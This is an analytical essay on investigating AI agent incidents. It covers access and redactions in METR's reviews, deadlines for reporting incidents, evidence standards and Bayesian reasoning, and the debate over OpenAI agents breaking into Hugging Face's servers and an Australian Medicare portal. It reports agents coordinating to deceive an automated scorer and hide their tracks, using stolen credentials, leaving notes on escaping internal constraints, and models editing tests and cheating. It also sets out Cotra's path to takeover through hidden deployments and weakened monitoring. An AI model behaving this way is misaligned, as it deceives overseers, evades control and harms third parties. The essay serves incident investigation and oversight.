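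Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what is driving the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks METR worries about. He also said that METR had "complete independence" in reaching its conclusions.

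His argument is reasonable for a report about research methods but would be much weaker for one about an incident. A description of how an agent broke into a stranger's server, and what its developer knew at the time, wouldn't necessarily help a competitor train a better model, and the server's owner has a strong claim to see it. If METR's incident report has similar redactions, Anthropic will need a better reason for them.

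Deep access for the investigator therefore doesn't guarantee that others can check the result. METR had less access at OpenAI than in the November review, but it could publish most of the evidence for its OpenAI conclusions, a larger share than readers got from the November review. Zvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. That would require no new agency, and a committee could read the sensitive parts in private.

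Reviewers can also make the host's influence easier to see. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the company's text, with an appendix on the differences. An incident investigator could likewise publish drafts from before and after the company's comments, leaving out only genuine secrets.

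Anthropic has separately committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company continuously. If they are in place when an incident happens, nobody has to negotiate access afterwards, when the company knows what there is to hide. But they would depend on the company's goodwill every day, so the terms on redaction and dismissal would matter even more than for a visiting team.

### When a company has to tell somebody

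These investigations cannot begin until somebody knows about the incident, and the victim may be the last to find out. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

The Australians were notified 84 days after the access. OpenAI discovered what had happened 44 to 74 days after the access, so the notice came 10 to 40 days after the discovery. Until then, the Australians had no warning to close the gap, preserve their logs or check whether anyone else had used the same route. If they kept detailed logs for only 30 days, the entries for 18 June would have been gone by 18 July, before OpenAI discovered the access.

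Most legal deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so they limit only the second part of the delay. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's voluntary code of practice gives signatories five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious disruption to critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, allows 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

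If a 72-hour limit had applied to the Medicare case, the notice would have come one to five weeks earlier. The limit would not have shortened the six weeks or more before OpenAI discovered the access. Only better monitoring or a duty to search could shorten that delay.

It isn't clear that the case would have counted under California's law, either. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. An agent that gets into a statistics portal and hurts nobody would probably fall outside all of them. The Hugging Face attack comes closer to qualifying, but the agents mostly meant to deceive an automated scorer, and it is debatable whether that amounts to deceiving OpenAI.

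The European and Californian reports also go to the authorities, not to the organisation whose systems the agent entered. California's emergency office, for example, can't preserve logs held in Australia. For an investigator, prompt notice to the victim is probably more useful than prompt notice to a regulator, because the victim holds evidence that the developer doesn't have and may soon delete it.

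The state rules may not last. Zvi describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules. If Congress passes something like it, the definition of an incident will matter as much as the deadline. A definition that requires serious injury would exclude nearly every case investigators have learned from so far.

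## How much evidence is enough for which conclusion

A company with a 72-hour deadline has to report an incident before anyone knows why the agent acted. It can still report honestly if it claims only what its evidence supports. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported that an autonomous agent had broken in. All it wrote about the model behind the agent was "used LLM still not known". The company had more than 17,000 logged events by then, according to a ZDNET article reposted by SoylentNews. Those events were ample proof of a break-in but didn't identify the model.

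### Five claims

Each claim about an incident needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What would strengthen it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| This action occurred | A tool call with its result, and a check that the effect is really there | A matching log from the affected system that the agent couldn't have written | The effect is missing, or the record is false |
| This system did it | A link that an impostor couldn't easily copy, such as a secret credential used in the run | The developer's transcript of the same actions at the same times | Somebody else had the same access and probably used it |
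| It knew this was unauthorised | Proof that the limit reached the model, and reasoning written before the act that acknowledges it | Reruns in which it hides this action more often than harmless ones | The scaffold had cut the limit out, or the model had good reason to think it had permission |
| It would do so again | Enough unchanged reruns to give a rate and an interval | The same behaviour in new situations that the model doesn't take for tests | A rate near zero across many realistic reruns |
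| This caused it | A comparison in which only the suspected cause changes, and the rate changes by more than chance | A stronger dose with a larger effect, or retraining without the suspect data | The rate stays the same without it, even when other possible causes are absent too |

Investigators don't have to settle these claims in order. The firm that lost its invoices could use reruns to show that the missing line made deletions more likely, and then repair the scaffold, without finding out what the model knew.

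When many agents take part, a claim about what they knew needs evidence for each of them. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned explainer that draws on METR's findings, counts at least 20 transcripts out of 1,206 in which an agent asked itself whether it should join the attack or other cheating. This is good evidence that those agents considered whether they were permitted to take part, but it is little evidence about the hundreds that never raised the question. Even for one agent, there may be no clear answer. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that a model may be "split-brained", holding a belief at one point in its text and not at another.

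A claim that an agent would do something again has to state the conditions. The same post reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated egregiously on puzzles and that prompting rarely stopped it, but most of the cheating disappeared when the researchers made the model play against a human. It would be misleading to say without qualification either that the model cheats or that it doesn't.

Claims about causes are the easiest to make too early. Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism* quotes a Reuters report from July about earlier warning signs at OpenAI. One agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints, and monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether any of this was linked to the attack. A transcript of a July agent reading such notes would be strong evidence of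 a link, but OpenAI didn't need to prove a link before checking its sandboxes and monitors.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose the firm starts with a 10 percent chance that the model knew the employee would object to the deletion. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Somebody then finds a remark in the chain of thought that the folder might still be in use. Models that knew would write such a remark in 50 percent of runs, and models that didn't know would write it in 10 percent. The ratio of these two figures, 5, is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it:

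odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio = (1/9) × 5 = 5/9

Odds of 5 to 9 equal a probability of 5/14, or about 36 percent. If a second, independent finding also has a ratio of 5, the odds become 25 to 9, or about 74 percent. The second finding might come from fresh reruns in which the agent conceals this deletion more often than harmless ones.

Now suppose the second finding is another remark in the same chain of thought, that the owner might want the files. Taken alone, this remark would also have a ratio of 5. But the model reads its own earlier reasoning, so one doubt tends to lead to another whether or not the model really knew. Suppose that after the first remark, the second follows in 90 percent of runs where the model knew and 80 percent where it didn't. Its ratio is then only 0.90/0.80, or 1.125:

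(5/9) × 1.125 = 0.625, or about 38.5 percent

The second remark therefore adds about 3 percentage points, whereas counting it as independent would have added 38. A classifier's flag adds nothing if it is based only on the first remark and the firm has already read that remark. Reruns that start after the remark have the same problem because they all contain it, so the firm should start them earlier.

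Investigators usually guess these ratios, but they can measure some of them on cases with known answers. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a rough way to build a pair of such cases. In one, a model with a secret side task sends $500 to an address one letter away from a friend's. In the other, a model pays the friend correctly, and the researchers then change that letter throughout the record so that it shows the same payment as the first. Only the first model did anything wrong. If a method of investigation accused the guilty model in half of such pairs and the innocent one in a tenth, an accusation would have a ratio of 5.

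The conclusion also depends heavily on the starting probability, so two people could agree about every transcript and still disagree about the model. After two independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, someone who began at 2 percent would be at about 34 percent, and someone who began at 50 percent would be at about 96 percent.

### What the decision requires

A decision-maker rarely needs to be certain. If acting on a false alarm would lose *F*, and failing to act on a real problem would lose *M*, acting is better when the probability *p* of a real problem is high enough:

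*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose switching the agent off for a week costs the firm $2,000 in staff time, while leaving it on would cost $40,000 on average if the agent does knowingly delete files people need. The threshold is 2,000/42,000, or about 5 percent. The firm's initial estimate of 10 percent is above that, so it should switch the agent off before anyone reads the chain of thought.

Notifying a victim should require even less evidence, because a false alarm takes the recipient a few hours to check, while a victim that isn't notified may lose the logs. The developer needs reasonable evidence that its agent reached the other system, but doesn't need to establish the agent's motive.

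Retraining is expensive, and it can make things worse if it teaches a model to hide its reasoning. A developer should usually wait to retrain until it has measured how often the problem occurs and tested its cause, and should keep a copy of the old model for investigators.

To establish legal liability, US civil courts generally require that a claim be more likely true than not, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Much of the argument will probably concern people's conduct rather than the model's knowledge. Dawn Song, a UC Berkeley computer scientist who helped develop ExploitGym, told ZDNET that the test essentially comes with its own sandbox, but companies can use another. In a negligence case, evidence that OpenAI had replaced a strict sandbox with a weaker one would probably matter more than anything an agent wrote.

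A scientific claim can wait longest, because other researchers will build on it and need to be able to check it. The Indian Express' *Did OpenAI’s AI agents go ‘rogue’?* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI in July to release the agents' traces so that the whole research community could study them. The public report quotes so little of the agents' reasoning that outsiders can't check most of its conclusions about motives.

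Under the formula, one false alarm does little harm, but false alarms add up. Investigations take a lot of work, so if a monitor raises too many alarms, investigators can't examine them properly. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* adds that past sensationalism about AI makes people less likely to believe a real case. It also notes that developers have many options between doing nothing and withdrawing a model. They can accept a less useful agent in return for stricter monitoring, or give the safety team more staff and computing power. These steps are worth taking on weaker evidence than a full withdrawal would require.

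A missed warning can do much more harm than a false alarm. If OpenAI's responders had stopped the hacking test on 27 June and found nothing serious, the company would have lost some time on an evaluation. They let it continue, and two weeks later agents were inside another company's servers. Even allowing for hindsight, a modest chance of a break-in would have justified a short pause.

### Is the Hugging Face attack a warning?

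Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, gave her personal view soon after their report came out. In the typical public case six months earlier, a single agent had edited its test cases or opened an answer file. Now more than 1,000 agents had worked together for days on ways to fool a scorer and cover their tracks. She wrote that, compared with the earlier cases, the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

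The route Cotra has in mind goes through an AI company. Agents would set up a hidden deployment there, draw newer models into it and weaken the monitoring. They would gradually gain control as the company handed over more of its work. Cotra expects agents to be capable of the first step, a lasting hidden deployment, within about six months, by the end of February 2027. She isn't sure there will be another warning this clear, because later agents could hide better.

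Cotra's facts are well supported, but "more than half of the way" is her impression of distance, not a probability. The weakest step in her argument is from fooling a scorer to hiding from people. She acknowledges that these agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but thinks they easily could have been if they had focused on human investigators. She may be right, but OpenAI had put what the agents would do in other circumstances outside the investigation's scope.

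Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* accepts most of the same facts but reaches a much calmer conclusion. It defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and proposes testing for it by whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. On this view, the agents were obeying when they broke out, because they did so to serve an assigned goal more perfectly, and responsibility lies with the people who set the goal and the conditions. Alan Woodward had made a similar point in July, saying that the agent had "not gone rogue" but had cheated at what it was asked to do (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*).

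This is a good argument against calling the attack a rebellion. It applies less well to the agents that, as the article mentions, refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. Those agents seem to pass the article's test for agency, unless values that come from training don't count. Other agents gave up their own tasks to help the group. It is hard to see how that served their assigned goals, though training in teamwork could explain it. Investigators could test the obedience account by giving some agents a legitimate way to pass and seeing whether those agents leave the joint projects.

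The obedience account also doesn't refute Cotra's reading. Agents that only want to pass their tests could still find a hidden deployment useful. The two readings differ mainly on how far agents would go for an assigned goal, and one incident isn't enough evidence to settle that.

Some of the public argument was about how to describe the events. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, described them as the rise of three secret AI civilizations inside OpenAI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called this account "dangerously misleading", and Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, endorsed his criticism. Yet Seth agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that sandboxes and evaluations need massive improvement, so people who disagree about what the agents were can apparently still agree about what to fix.

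Other sceptics went further than the evidence allows. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun described the affair as part of a long campaign by OpenAI to make its technology look powerful. OpenAI does have that incentive, but Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI said anything publicly. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) rightly warns against repeating companies' first accounts. He also argues that the agents weren't really hacking because OpenAI had failed to restrict them properly. But they used stolen credentials to run commands on another company's servers, which is hacking however weak the sandbox was.

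A better reason to doubt bad intent is that many alarming behaviours in the research record turned out to have benign explanations. Early accounts of motive are also unreliable. In July, OpenAI's agents were supposedly fetching the test's answers, but a month later it emerged that many already had a way to get them. A developer that had retrained its model to stop it stealing answers would have been solving the wrong problem.

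But the harm was the same under either explanation. Hugging Face had to lock the agents out, and OpenAI had to close the routes they had used. If companies wait for proof of motive before taking such steps, they delay action on demonstrated harm, and the proof may never come. The delay would be longest with the most dangerous models, since, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes, a competent misaligned model is likely to act where it has plausible deniability. It makes sense to require good evidence of motive before calling a model malicious or choosing a long-term remedy, but not before containing it.

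### Machine-generated evidence in court

US federal courts treat the authenticity of evidence and its reliability as separate questions. To authenticate an item under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party only needs enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item is what the party says it is. Rule 702 sets a higher bar for expert opinions. The judge has to find it more likely than not that the opinion has a sufficient factual basis and comes from reliable methods.

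Rule 702 applies when a human expert relies on AI, but it does not clearly apply when a party offers AI output without an expert. According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), such output usually only has to be relevant and authentic, with no real hearing on reliability. A proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's standards to this output.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published the proposal for comment in August 2025 and decided in May 2026 not to advance it (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The American Civil Liberties Union had argued that courts already face AI evidence without expert testimony. The Justice Department thought existing rules were enough, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group, worried that the rule would cover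 routine evidence such as location data, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

The committee's redraft of Rule 707 would normally require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that experts invited to a meeting on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November, officials were slowly moving toward shelving the wider project on AI rules, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026). Rule 707 is therefore not in force and may never be. *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years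 away.

Ontario may act sooner. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes a proposal there that would require parties to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts. The proposal was awaiting the attorney general's approval on 18 November.

Even without a new rule, the debate offers a useful distinction for agent logs. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested that Rule 707 cover "computer-generated conclusions" instead of everything a machine generates. That would include a classifier's output that an agent meant to deceive someone, but not a server's log entry recording a deletion. The figure of about 700 attackers is partly a conclusion too, because it depends on how a model classified the transcripts. Anyone relying on that figure in court should expect questions about the model's error rate.

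The redraft's explanatory note lists what a judge would usually consider, including whether anyone has validated the method in similar circumstances, what records the system keeps and deletes, whether somebody can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to the system. The published findings on the Hugging Face attack would do poorly on several of these, since outsiders can't read the full transcripts and the investigators published no overall error rates for their sweeps.

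Under Rule 902(13), a party can authenticate computer output with a certificate, but Furman stresses that this doesn't make the output reliable. A hash chain doesn't make a log entry reliable either, since it protects false entries as well as true ones.

A chain of thought would be harder for a court to handle. The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because that rule relies on cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. A party could probably use the log alone to show what the agent wrote, but would probably need an expert to show what the model knew. The expert would have to explain why a model's written reasoning sometimes omits hints that influenced the model.

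The committee is also keeping a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve, although only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a deepfake challenge. Under this draft, a party that calls an item an AI fabrication must first offer evidence of that, and the other side must then show that the item is more likely than not authentic. Disputed transcripts could sensibly be handled the same way. A general warning that agents can falsify logs wouldn't be enough to cast doubt on a particular log, but a falsified tool result in the same transcript probably would be. The party relying on the transcript would then need evidence the agent couldn't have written, such as the victim's server log.
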